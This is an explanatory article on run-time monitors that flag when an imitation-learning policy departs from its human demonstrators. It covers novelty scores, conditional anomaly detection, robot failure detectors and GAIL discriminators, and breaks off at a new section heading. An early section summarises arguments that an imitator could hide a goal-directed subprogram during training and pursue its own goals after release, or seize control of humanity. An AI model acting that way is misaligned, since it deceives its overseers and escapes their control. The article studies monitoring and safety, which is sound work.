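# Unfamiliar inputs and non-human actions: detecting when an imitation learner departs from its demonstrators

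## What an imitator is, and two ways it can depart from its demonstrators

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of people doing it. A person drives a car, or steers a robot arm with a joystick, while a recorder stores each situation and the action the person took. A learning algorithm then fits a *policy* to the recordings, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. The people in the recordings are the *demonstrators*, and the policy that copies them is the *imitator*. The method suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to hold a wet cup.

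An imitator can depart from its demonstrators in two ways. It can meet a situation that none of them faced, where the recordings offer little guidance. Or it can do something that none of them would do, in a situation they faced every day. The designer of a run-time check (software that monitors the imitator while it works and raises an alarm) has to consider both, because a check for one can miss the other.

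### Behavioral cloning and compounding error

The plainest form of imitation learning is *behavioral cloning*. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents it as ordinary supervised learning: the situation is the input, the demonstrator's action is the right answer, and the algorithm penalizes the imitator for each recorded pair by

loss(s, a) = −ln π(a | s)

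where π(a | s) is the probability that the imitator gives to action a in situation s. A recorded action to which the imitator gave probability 0.95 adds 0.05 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. Over many passes through the data, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters in whatever direction lowers the average. (For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the usual penalty is the squared distance between the recorded action and the imitator's.)

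That average covers situations the demonstrators reached. Once the imitator runs on its own, its actions help determine which situations come next. If a cloned driver drifts a little toward the kerb, it has few examples of steering back, because careful demonstrators seldom drove that close. Its next action is less reliable, and the car may drift further. Researchers call the mismatch between the demonstrators' situations and the imitator's *covariate shift*, and the growth of small slips into large ones *compounding error*. Santana lists several possible sources of the first slip: a network too small to reproduce the demonstrators' choices, too few recordings, noisy sensors, and chance in the environment. A faithful imitator also copies the demonstrators' overshot turns and hesitation.

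A worst-case count gives a feel for the speed. Let the imitator err with probability at most ε at each step as long as it stays among the demonstrators' situations, and suppose that after its first error every later step is wrong as well. A first error at step t of a T-step run then costs T − t + 1 wrong steps. Summing over all t, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

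With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is about 5, compared with 0.1 if slips did no lasting damage. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the bound to about 20.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives this quadratic growth as the upper bound for discrete settings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in continuous control the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the physical system is stable by itself. The instability comes from the feedback loop between the system and an imperfect policy. It is less clear how much better training would help. That paper has preliminary evidence that more complex policies may escape the exponential growth, while *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*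 treats it as settled that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent it, and turns to richer data and to policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the same mismatch in language models, which continue a text that already contains their own earlier words.

One remedy is to collect the missing data. In the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm, the imitator acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the imitator visited, and the imitator retrains on the original data plus these answers. Santana reports that DAgger led to fewer failed laps than behavioral cloning in a kart-racing video game. But DAgger needs a demonstrator to be available throughout training, and it only adds situations that come up during training.

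Compounding error accounts for how an imitator gets into unfamiliar situations. It says less about the first slip, which happened in a familiar one.

### Why departures matter for safety

A prominent argument for the safety of imitators depends on their departures being few or small. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make it in an essay about extinction risk. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction and reject all six. Their own case is short:

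1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easily distinguishable from one".
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

So the catastrophe is unlikely. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Training makes those agents more competent, whatever form that competence takes, while it makes imitators harder to distinguish from people.

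This argument is persuasive for a good imitator, but it leaves open what an *approximate* imitator does when it errs. Step 4 is about overall quality, and a policy that acts like a human in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000 could do anything in the remaining one. Step 3 offers some hope for a run-time check. If a catastrophic imitator would be easy to tell from a human, software might also detect smaller, earlier departures while there is still time to act on them. But the argument does not establish this, because a long series of ordinary-looking actions could lead up to the first one that distinguishes the imitator from a human.

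Step 2 also has a gap, because no demonstrator has ever held total power, so there are no recordings of what one would do with it. In the online discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter raises the broader worry that people, and therefore imitations of people, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. If so, the danger in those circumstances comes from accurate imitation, and checking for departures from human behavior would not help.

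Two of the six arguments concern an imitator that stops acting like a human for reasons other than error. David Krueger argues that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner might pick up the simpler rule and follow it even when it leads to actions no human would take. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to account for the whole dataset, and that "human in most contexts, optimal in a few special ones" is a more complicated account of it than "human". The other argument, which they adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that the imitator might contain a goal-directed subprogram that allows the imitation during training and pursues its own goals after release. They reply that during training such a subprogram only approves the imitation. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should erode the subprogram.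 They concede that this reply is not conclusive, and that networks which reuse the same parameters in several places complicate it. If this reply is wrong, the imitator's departure from human behavior might first appear after release, in situations that looked normal.

Cohen has also argued that staying close to an approximate imitator gives limited protection. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for straying from a predictive model of trusted behavior, which they say is how developers train all the leading language models. An agent that stays near the model may still stray from the trusted behavior. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They can put a formal bound on its departures, but the imitator is so far intractable to compute without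 approximations, and builders who cannot have that guarantee must rely on monitoring.

### Four cases, and a driving example

*Input novelty* is how much the current situation differs from the demonstrated ones, whatever the imitator does in it. *Action deviation* is how much the imitator's action differs from the demonstrators' actions in that situation. The two can vary independently.

An imitator might drive a car by choosing among three actions: drive on, stop or reverse. Its demonstrators meet three situations, with the frequencies below. These numbers are assumptions about what human drivers do in the long run, and no finite set of recordings would match them exactly.

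| Situation | Share of all situations | Drive on | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear junction | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 |
| Pedestrian at the crossing | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.9899 | 0.0001 |
| Flooded road | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The clear junction and the crossing are *familiar situations*: the demonstrations represent them well. The flooded road is not. A set of 1,000 recorded situations has a 37 percent chance of containing no flood at all. That gives four cases:

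- **Familiar situation, human-like action.** The imitator stops for a pedestrian. There is nothing to flag.
- **Familiar situation, non-human action.** The imitator reverses at a clear junction, as one driver in 10,000 does.
- **Unfamiliar situation, human-like action.** The imitator stops at the flood. If it handles the flood well, this is *benign novelty*, and an alarm here is a nuisance.
- **Unfamiliar situation, non-human action.** The table has no example of this, because people at a flood do all three things fairly often. The imitator would need a fourth action, such as accelerating hard into the water.

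The last case is also the hardest to establish in practice, because even 10,000 recorded situations would contain only about ten floods. Ten floods are weak evidence of what people do in a flood and what they never do.

Human-like behavior is not necessarily safe, either. Three in ten drivers continue into the water, and an imitator that does so three times in ten is copying them faithfully.

"Non-human action" covers two cases that a builder needs to separate. The first is an action that almost no demonstrator would take, such as reversing at a clear junction. The table gives this a probability of 0.0001 rather than zero, on the assumption that someone has done it, and a single occurrence is enough to justify a look. The second is an action that people sometimes take but the imitator takes far too often. One human driver in a hundred drives on at a pedestrian, so a single occurrence proves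 little, but an imitator that drives on at every second pedestrian has departed from its demonstrators. At the human rate, three or more such passes in ten encounters would happen by chance about once in 8,800 sets of ten. A check that scores one action at a time and keeps no tally cannot distinguish this imitator from an unlucky sample of human driving.

Training does not reliably prevent either kind of departure. Suppose the imitator reverses at one clear junction in a hundred, which is a hundred times the human rate, and drives on correspondingly less often. Its average loss at clear junctions is then 0.209, against 0.199 for a perfect copy, a rise of about 5 percent that someone watching the training curve could easily overlook. The rise is small because behavioral cloning computes the loss on the demonstrators' actions, and demonstrators hardly ever reverse. The extra reversals increase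 the loss only by slightly lowering the probability of driving on. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once a policy runs on its own, and attributes this to situations missing from the data. In this example, the imitator reverses too often despite its low error, even though no situation is missing from the data.

### Splitting surprise into two parts

*Surprise*, the negative natural logarithm of an event's probability, puts situations and actions on one scale. An event that is certain to happen has a surprise of 0 *nats*, the unit of surprise, and rarer events have higher values. The behavioral-cloning loss is also a surprise, but it is computed for a demonstrator's action under the imitator's probabilities, whereas a check on the imitator computes the surprise of the imitator's action under the demonstrators' probabilities.

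The probability that a demonstrator meets situation s and takes action a there is the probability of the situation times the probability of the action given the situation:

p(s, a) = p(s) × p(a | s)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

surprise(s, a) = surprise(s) + surprise(a given s)

The first term measures input novelty and the second measures action deviation. A *joint score*, which rates the situation and the action together as one event, contains both but gives only their total. Here are all nine pairs in the driving example, from the highest total to the lowest (totals rounded after adding):

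| Situation and action | surprise(s) | surprise(a given s) | surprise(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, reverse | 2.31 | 9.21 | 11.52 |
| Clear junction, reverse | 0.11 | 9.21 | 9.32 |
| Flood, reverse | 6.91 | 1.61 | 8.52 |
| Flood, drive on | 6.91 | 1.20 | 8.11 |
| Flood, stop | 6.91 | 0.69 | **7.60** |
| Pedestrian, drive on | 2.31 | 4.61 | **6.92** |
| Clear junction, stop | 0.11 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
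| Pedestrian, stop | 2.31 | 0.01 | 2.32 |
| Clear junction, drive on | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The two totals in bold are in the wrong order. Stopping at a flood is the most common action there, yet it scores 7.60 nats, while driving on at a pedestrian, which 99 drivers in 100 avoid, scores 6.92. Any alarm threshold low enough to flag driving at the pedestrian therefore also flags every action at every flood, including stopping. If the threshold is raised until stopping at a flood no longer triggers the alarm, driving at the pedestrian doesn't trigger it either.

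Joint scores can still be useful, since a threshold of 9 nats catches both near-impossible reversals without flagging the flood. At these frequencies, a lower threshold would add only one alarm per 1,000 situations. But it would flag every flood, however well the imitator handles it, and a fleet in a wet region would meet far more than one flood per 1,000 situations. Whoever receives the alarm also cannot tell from the total score whether the road or the driving was unusual.

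Scoring the two terms separately gives the right order. Surprise(a given s) is 4.61 nats for failing to stop for a pedestrian and 0.69 for stopping at the flood, so a threshold of 4 separates them. Surprise(s) is higher for the flood, at 6.91 nats compared with 2.31 for the pedestrian.

### The older distinction: point and contextual anomalies

Statisticians and data miners have studied this problem as anomaly detection. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of the field, distinguishes a *point anomaly*, which is odd compared with all the rest of the data, from a *contextual* (or *conditional*) *anomaly*, which is odd only in its context. Spending $1,000 may be normal for a shopper in Christmas week but anomalous in July. To look for contextual anomalies, an analyst first has to separate the attributes that fix the context (the date) from those to be judged within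 it (the amount). In imitation learning, these are the situation and the action, so the flood is a point anomaly and driving on at a pedestrian is a contextual one. The survey also lists *collective anomalies*, groups of records that are odd together even though each may look fine alone. The actions of the imitator that drives on at every second pedestrian are an anomaly of this kind.

*Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) notes that most existing methods are unconditional and look for outliers across all attributes at once. Hong and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data*, describe how such methods go wrong when used to find wrong tags in a collection of photographs. A joint score flags correctly tagged photographs of rare subjects because the subjects are rare,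 and it can miss a wrong tag on a common subject because the common subject keeps the total down. This closely matches the driving example, where the flood is the rare subject and driving on is the wrong tag, and it produces the same pair of totals as above.

A detector that ignores the situation does even worse. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction for systems with several sensors, and criticizes detectors that learn a single picture of what is normal by averaging over contexts. In the driving example, such a detector would score an action by how often people take it across all situations. People drive on in about 86 percent of them, so driving on when there is a pedestrian would score 0.16 nats, the lowest score of any action.

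There is some evidence that conditioning on context helps outside worked examples. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) reports that conditional models can beat unconditional ones of the same architecture. An early test on human decisions, closer to the case of an imitator, appears in *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2026; older work, despite the date). They looked for unusual choices between hospital and home treatment among pneumonia patients by estimating how probable each choice was given the patient's condition. Three physicians reviewed 100 cases, and their answers marked 23 of the decisions as anomalous. Averaged over thresholds that would falsely flag at most one normal case in 20, the best method caught about a fifth of the anomalous decisions, where random flagging would have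 caught 2.5 percent. The sample was small, and an earlier detector had picked 21 of the cases, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, judging each choice given the patient's condition provided a real signal, though the method missed most of the anomalous decisions.

A conditional score also depends on how accurately the situation is described. Wilkinghoff and colleagues stress that a system often has to infer its context from uncertain evidence. If the car's camera misses the pedestrian and the check uses the same camera, it will score driving on as if the junction were clear. That score is 0.05 nats, so the alarm stays off.

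## Checking whether the situation is unfamiliar

In the driving example, surprise(s) is easy to compute, because there are only three situations and the table gives their frequencies. A real car's situation is a stream of camera images. No two of them match exactly, so nobody can count how often each one occurs, and a check for input novelty has to estimate how unlike the demonstrations an image is. Building such a check takes three steps:

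1. Choose a representation of the situation: either the raw sensor readings or an *embedding*, a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from them.
2. Fit a score to the representations of demonstrated situations, or of situations from the imitator's successful runs.
3. At run time, compute the score of each new input and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

None of these steps uses the imitator's action, so a builder can add the check to almost any imitator. However, the score will be the same whatever the imitator does next.

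### Choosing a representation

Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a small camera movement changes nearly all of them, while a child stepping off the kerb changes only a few. Recent detectors therefore mostly compare embeddings, and the builder has to choose a network to compute them.

One candidate is the imitator's own image encoder, the part of its network that turns images into the numbers it uses to choose an action. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoder for robots that fold towels and assemble parts, and adds readings of the robot's state, such as whether its gripper is open. For towel folding, the representation has 4,176 numbers. Two situations are then close together if they produce similar numbers, and this similarity is usually what matters for the imitator's behavior.

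*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses a general-purpose image network instead. Its detector needs no access to the imitator's internals, but it also picks up changes that don't affect the imitator.

### Four novelty scores

A simple score is the distance to the nearest cluster of demonstrations. Xu and colleagues call their version PCA-kmeans. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the demonstrations' embeddings vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those. The k-means algorithm then sorts the shortened embeddings into 64 clusters and records the center c_k of each. For a new input with shortened embedding z,

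score(s) = the smallest ‖z − c_k‖ over all k

This requires no neural-network training beyond the encoder. However, it treats a one-unit difference as equally important in every direction, even if the demonstrations vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another.

The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for that by measuring in standard deviations. With μ as the mean of the demonstrations' embeddings and Σ as their covariance matrix (how much each coordinate varies, and which ones vary together),

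d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates that vary independently: brightness, with a standard deviation of 10, and lane position, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new image is 5 units brighter than average and 2 units from the average lane position. Brightness contributes most of the ordinary distance. Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by its standard deviation, which gives 0.5 for brightness and 4 for lane position, so d is about 4.03 and nearly all of it comes from lane position. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) computes this distance on embeddings from a robot-arm imitator's encoder, after shortening them with PCA.

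If the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, surprise equals d²/2 plus a constant, so the distance can be used in place of surprise. But a single Gaussian has only one center. If half the demonstrations took place at noon and half at midnight, the center might correspond to dusk, which would then get the lowest score even though nobody drove at dusk. Rolland and colleagues reduce this problem by storing a separate mean and standard deviation for every patch of the image at every moment of the demonstrated task. They score a new image by its distance from the moment that fits it best.

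Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses a *flow*, which is a neural network that learns to carry data along smooth paths to random noise. Training pairs each observation o with a noise vector Z from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the network f learns the direction from o to Z at every point on the line between them:

f(o + t(Z − o), t) ≈ Z − o, for t from 0 to 1

At run time, a single step in the learned direction gives an estimate of the noise, and the score is its squared length:

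Ẑ = o + f(o, 0)

score(s) = ‖Ẑ‖²

Xu and colleagues reason that the flow carries familiar observations to ordinary Gaussian noise and unfamiliar ones to points farther from the origin. With only one step, though, the score is not quite an estimate of density. At t = 0 the network receives o but no information about Z. If training draws the noise independently of o, as is usual, the best prediction of Z − o is its average, −o. Ẑ is then close to zero for every familiar observation, common or rare. A high score means that the network failed to reproduce −o on an input unlike its training data. The score is still a useful sign of novelty, but it does not measure surprise in nats.

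*Random network distillation* (RND) relies on this kind of failure by design. The builder creates a target network with random weights and never trains it. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the demonstrated situations:

score(s) = ‖f_target(s) − f_predictor(s)‖²

The target's outputs have no meaning and serve only as something for the predictor to learn. The predictor is trained only on the demonstrations, so its error is small near them and tends to stay large elsewhere. This is not guaranteed, because a network sometimes generalizes correctly to inputs it was not trained on, and such an input would get a low score despite being unfamiliar.

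### Nine scores compared on robots

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failed *rollouts* (complete runs of the imitator on a task) in a system they call FAIL-Detect. The detectors learned only from successful runs. In simulation, imitators trained on human demonstrations put a square nut on a rod, moved a can, passed a hammer between two arms, and assembled a frame. In half of the simulated settings, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimeters partway through the run. A physical two-armed robot folded a red towel in one task, and in another stood up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill.

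Five of the nine scores use only observations: logpZO, PCA-kmeans, NatPN, CFM, and lopO, which is the flow's likelihood for the observation itself. RND and DER also use the planned actions. STAC and SPARC use only actions. STAC compares the imitator's successive plans with one another, and SPARC measures how smooth the planned movement is.

Four simulated tasks, with and without the camera bump, under two measures of accuracy, make 16 comparisons:

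| Score | What it reads | In the top three | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observations | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 |
| RND | Observations and actions | 10 of 16 | 2 |
| STAC | Actions | 9 of 16 | 4 |
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 3 of 16 | 0 |

(The paper gives both figures for logpZO's first places.) The result supports logpZO more strongly than it supports novelty checks in general. RND uses the actions here, so its high ranking is not evidence for input novelty alone, and STAC came close to both methods without using the observations at all. However, STAC took 1.45 seconds per time step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished.

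The best score in each setting averaged a *balanced accuracy* of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the physical robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failed rollouts that the detector flags and the share of successful rollouts that it passes, so guessing gives 50 percent. These averages use whichever score turned out best in each setting, so a builder who has to commit to one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

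PCA-kmeans was more competitive on the physical robot, where it reached the top three in 7 of 12 comparisons, against 9 for logpZO and 8 for RND. This could mean that simple clustering is less affected by scarce data. But the robot comparisons left out STAC, which was too slow, and used at most 50 rollouts per setting, compared with up to 2,000 in simulation.

These tests also measure task failure, which is only a rough proxy for departure from human behavior. A demonstrator can also drop a nut, and an imitator can succeed with a movement no person would make.

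### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) use a novelty score during training to decide when the imitator should hand control to the demonstrator. Their method, RND-DAgger, is a variant of DAgger, in which the demonstrator's corrections become new training data. The imitator acts by itself until the RND novelty score, computed from the situation alone, rises above a threshold, which in their experiments was twice the average score on the training data. The demonstrator then takes over until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps.

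Earlier variants compare the imitator's action with the demonstrator's. Biré and colleagues object that people often act differently in the same situation, so a difference between two actions is a noisy sign of error. In a racing game, RND-DAgger handed over control 368 times, while two variants that compare actions did so 2,785 and 3,437 times. The three resulting imitators each completed a lap in 94 or 95 percent of attempts. But in a simulated running task, RND-DAgger needed 708 handovers, while one of the action-comparing variants needed only 312.

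Most of these experiments used a program as the demonstrator, so they could be repeated many times. In a smaller trial with a human player, RND-DAgger did about as well as a method in which the player watches constantly and decides when to step in, and it took less of the player's time.

The method assumes that an imitator needs help only in unfamiliar situations. If the imitator has picked up a bad habit in a familiar situation, the score stays low and no one corrects it. Biré and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, known as the *noisy TV*. A source of endlessly changing images, such as a screen showing static, could keep the score high even though nothing relevant to the task has changed.

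### Non-human actions in familiar situations

If a builder sets the threshold in the driving example at 5 nats, only the flood exceeds it. The clear junction scores 0.105. In 100,000 situations, the imitator that reverses at one clear junction in a hundred encounters 90,000 clear junctions and reverses at about 900 of them. The check raises about 100 alarms, one for each flood, and none for the reversals.

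Changing the threshold does not help, because the clear junction has the lowest surprise of the three situations, so any threshold low enough to flag it also flags the other two. A better detector would not help either, because these figures are already calculated with the exact frequency of each situation.

A novelty check may still catch a bad action a little later, through its consequences. Xu and colleagues found that logpZO's score for the nut task jumped as the nut slipped out of the gripper, which turned an ordinary situation into an unfamiliar one. This probably explains how a score computed without the actions can detect failures in undisturbed runs. Even with the camera in its usual place, the frame-assembly imitator failed in 23 percent of rollouts. An alarm after the event is often soon enough for a dropped nut, but a car that has reversed out of a junction may have hit something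 by the time its camera shows an unfamiliar scene.

Ahmed and Begum argue that imitators often fail inside their training distribution, because small differences at the start grow over the run. They trained imitators to pick up a piece of candy and to put an object in a bowl, with 45 demonstrations of each task. When they shifted the objects by up to 5 centimeters and turned them by up to 30 degrees, the imitators succeeded in only 20 to 25 percent of runs. These rates are best read as approximate, since some of the reported rates do not correspond to a whole number of runs. The shifts were measured from the objects' positions in the demonstrations, so it is debatable whether the new situations still count as familiar. Builders often train several copies of an imitator and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar input, but in this study five copies tended to produce the same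 wrong action, and their disagreement predicted failure hardly better than chance.

Their own monitor, TAIL-Safe, combines the Mahalanobis score, which measures novelty, with two others that rate how visible the object is to the camera and how well the gripper lines up with it. A network then uses the situation and the action together to predict the lowest combined score over the rest of the run. Ahmed and Begum trained it on about 500 simulated rollouts per task, of which about 40 percent failed. When TAIL-Safe corrected the actions it rated unsafe, every test rollout succeeded.

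The monitor's accuracy depended heavily on how it weighted the three scores. With equal weights, it rated all 152 safe rollouts in one test as unsafe, partly because the gripper unavoidably hides the object during a grasp. With weights that a network learned for each phase of the task, it correctly rated all 152 safe rollouts and 116 of the 118 unsafe ones. However, the paper gives the same counts for the rollouts used to train the weights, so these results may come from the training data.

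Some departures consist of familiar situations in the wrong order. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, for example, every image still looks like one from the demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues' detector matches each image to the moment of the demonstrations it most resembles. This lets the detector follow a robot that works faster or slower than a person but, as they acknowledge, makes it less sensitive to errors of sequence.

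### What the representation leaves out

Two inputs with the same embedding get the same score, however different they are. An encoder trained together with the imitator tends to keep information that helps predict the demonstrators' actions. If the recordings contain no floods, training doesn't reward the encoder for representing standing water. A flooded road may then have almost the same embedding as a clear junction, and the check fails to flag the new situation.

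Xu and colleagues observed a milder version of this. Their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

PCA can remove information that the encoder kept. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding responds to standing water. That coordinate barely changes in dry demonstrations, so PCA discards it, and neither PCA-kmeans nor a Mahalanobis distance on the shortened embedding will detect the water when it appears. A builder can guard against this by also scoring the discarded part, which is the difference between the full embedding and its reconstruction from the coordinates that PCA kept.

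### Foreign images that score as familiar

Even when the representation keeps everything, a density score can rank inputs in the wrong order. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. These models, which estimate a probability density for images, gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like the ones they were trained on.

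A year later, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation that a biased coin can illustrate. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a surprise of 10.5 nats. A sequence with the expected 90 heads has a surprise of 32.5. But only one sequence has 100 heads, while an enormous number have 90, so 100 heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. An alarm that responds only to high surprise would treat it as the most normal outcome. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and flag it if the likelihood is either too high or too low. Their test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

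Later work has found that the problem is widespread. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 10 percent for flows trained on the same photographs and tested on the same house numbers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent, while these flows get the order wrong more than nine times in ten. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that many kinds of network give higher density to simple images, with smooth backgrounds and little detail, even among ordinary test photographs.

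As a remedy, some researchers compare the likelihood with that of a second, background model. Others adjust it for the image's complexity, which they can measure by the size of the compressed file. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained models usually detect foreign images better than fully trained ones. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests reducing the number of dimensions first, which is a reason to score embeddings instead of pixels.

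The worry for a driving check is that simple inputs, such as a fogged lens or a blank wall, might get a higher density than an ordinary street. Scores that avoid the raw likelihood are probably safer here, and there is some evidence for this on robots. When Rolland and colleagues tested a soldering robot, logpZO reached an AUROC of 82.6 percent, while lopO, which uses the likelihood directly, reached 76.2 percent. Their own distance-based score reached 86.7 percent.

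### Unfamiliar but harmless

At 5 nats, the check flags the imitator even for stopping at a flood. Harmless novelty like this is common outside the example too. Rolland and colleagues mention a fly landing on the table, and their recordings include a person walking past in the background. They contrast these with real failures, such as a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron.

The difference had a large effect on their results. When they counted harmless oddities in the soldering task as normal, the share of normal images that their detector passed fell by 23 percent. They therefore added a filter to their system, FIDeL. When the novelty score is high, a vision-language model (a network that takes both pictures and text) receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image, and a map of the patches that look odd. It then classifies the oddity as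 harmless or a failure. With the filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8 percent of failure images and passed 74.8 percent of the others. This is an improvement, but FIDeL still raised an alarm on about a quarter of the images in which nothing had gone seriously wrong. The filter also classified a few failures as harmless.

Xu and colleagues had similar trouble when they used a green towel in the spill task, whose demonstrations contained only white and grey ones. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, most of the scores did worse in changed settings like this, and at times they flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones. Thresholds set on successful runs in the changed setting worked better, but a builder can collect such runs only for anticipated changes. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. If so, some of the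 apparent false alarms marked real departures from the demonstrations.

### Scoring what follows an action

A detector for surgical robots does read the imitator's actions, but it uses them as context and does not judge them. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, train a flow on successful demonstrations to learn what the camera normally shows four steps later, given the four most recent views and the commands that follow them. At run time the detector works backwards from the view that actually appeared to a noise vector, much as logpZO does, and a long vector means that the view was not a normal result of those commands. In terms of surprise, this adds a third part to the sum. With s′ as the situation that follows,

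surprise(s, a, s′) = surprise(s) + surprise(a given s) + surprise(s′ given s and a)

and the detector estimates the last part.

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, with 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it detected 95.6 percent of the failures and raised false alarms on 2.5 percent of the successes. Without the commands as context, it detected 83.4 percent of the failures. An adapted version of logpZO, which uses only the current observation, detected 61.9 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

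The difference is clearest when a camera freezes. With the wrist camera frozen, the detector raised an alarm in 9 of 10 rollouts, compared with 1 for logpZO and none for RND. Each frozen frame looks familiar, so the fault is detectable only because the view stays the same while the robot receives commands to move. Similarly, when the gripper drifted sideways while holding a ring, the detector raised an alarm in all 20 rollouts, and logpZO and RND in none.

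The advantage depended heavily on the camera. With a fixed camera farther away, the detector found only 46.2 percent of failures, about the same as logpZO. Using recent views as context can also hide a problem present from the start. When the needle began in an unfamiliar position, the fixed-camera version detected 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO detected 19. Huang and colleagues suspect that an abnormal history weakens the score, and suggest combining it with an observation score like logpZO.

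In 230 of the 320 failures, the researchers caused the fault themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open or changing how far the arm moved for a given command. The detector is well suited to such faults in carrying out an action, but less suited to a bad choice of action. If the imitator reverses at a clear junction, the car moves backwards and the street recedes in the camera image, which is the normal result of that command. The score therefore stays low unless reversing is so rare in the demonstrations that the flow never learned what it looks like.

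## Training a classifier to tell the imitator from its demonstrators

A novelty check's score ignores the action, so the check misses an imitator that reverses at one clear junction in a hundred. A classifier that takes both the situation and the action as input could catch this if trained on examples of human driving and of the imitator's driving. One well-known method of training imitators produces such a classifier, called a *discriminator*, as a by-product.

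### How adversarial imitation works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method, which is usually shortened to GAIL. It trains two networks against each other. The imitator chooses actions. The discriminator D takes a situation-action pair and estimates the probability that the pair came from the imitator. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current imitator, usually in a simulator, and record its situation-action pairs.
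2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on those pairs and falls on the demonstrators' pairs.
3. Adjust the imitator by reinforcement learning, with ln D(s, a) as the cost of each step, so that it comes to favor actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrators.

Both networks work on the same quantity. The discriminator's updates raise it and the imitator's updates lower it:

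average of ln D(s, a) over the imitator's pairs + average of ln(1 − D(s, a)) over the demonstrators' pairs

(The full objective has an optional bonus for varied actions, which Ho and Ermon left out of most of their experiments.)

Step 3 also takes into account penalties at later steps. If a small drift towards the kerb leads to situations that demonstrators seldom reach, the discriminator detects those situations and the drift is penalized. Behavioral cloning has no such penalty, so its errors compound more. On a simulated humanoid learning to walk, cloning never got above 60 percent of the demonstrators' performance, while GAIL matched them with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed less data than GAIL. The demonstrators in all these tests were trained programs, not people, and GAIL needed about as much simulated practice as those programs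 had needed to learn the tasks from scratch.

### Keeping the discriminator after training

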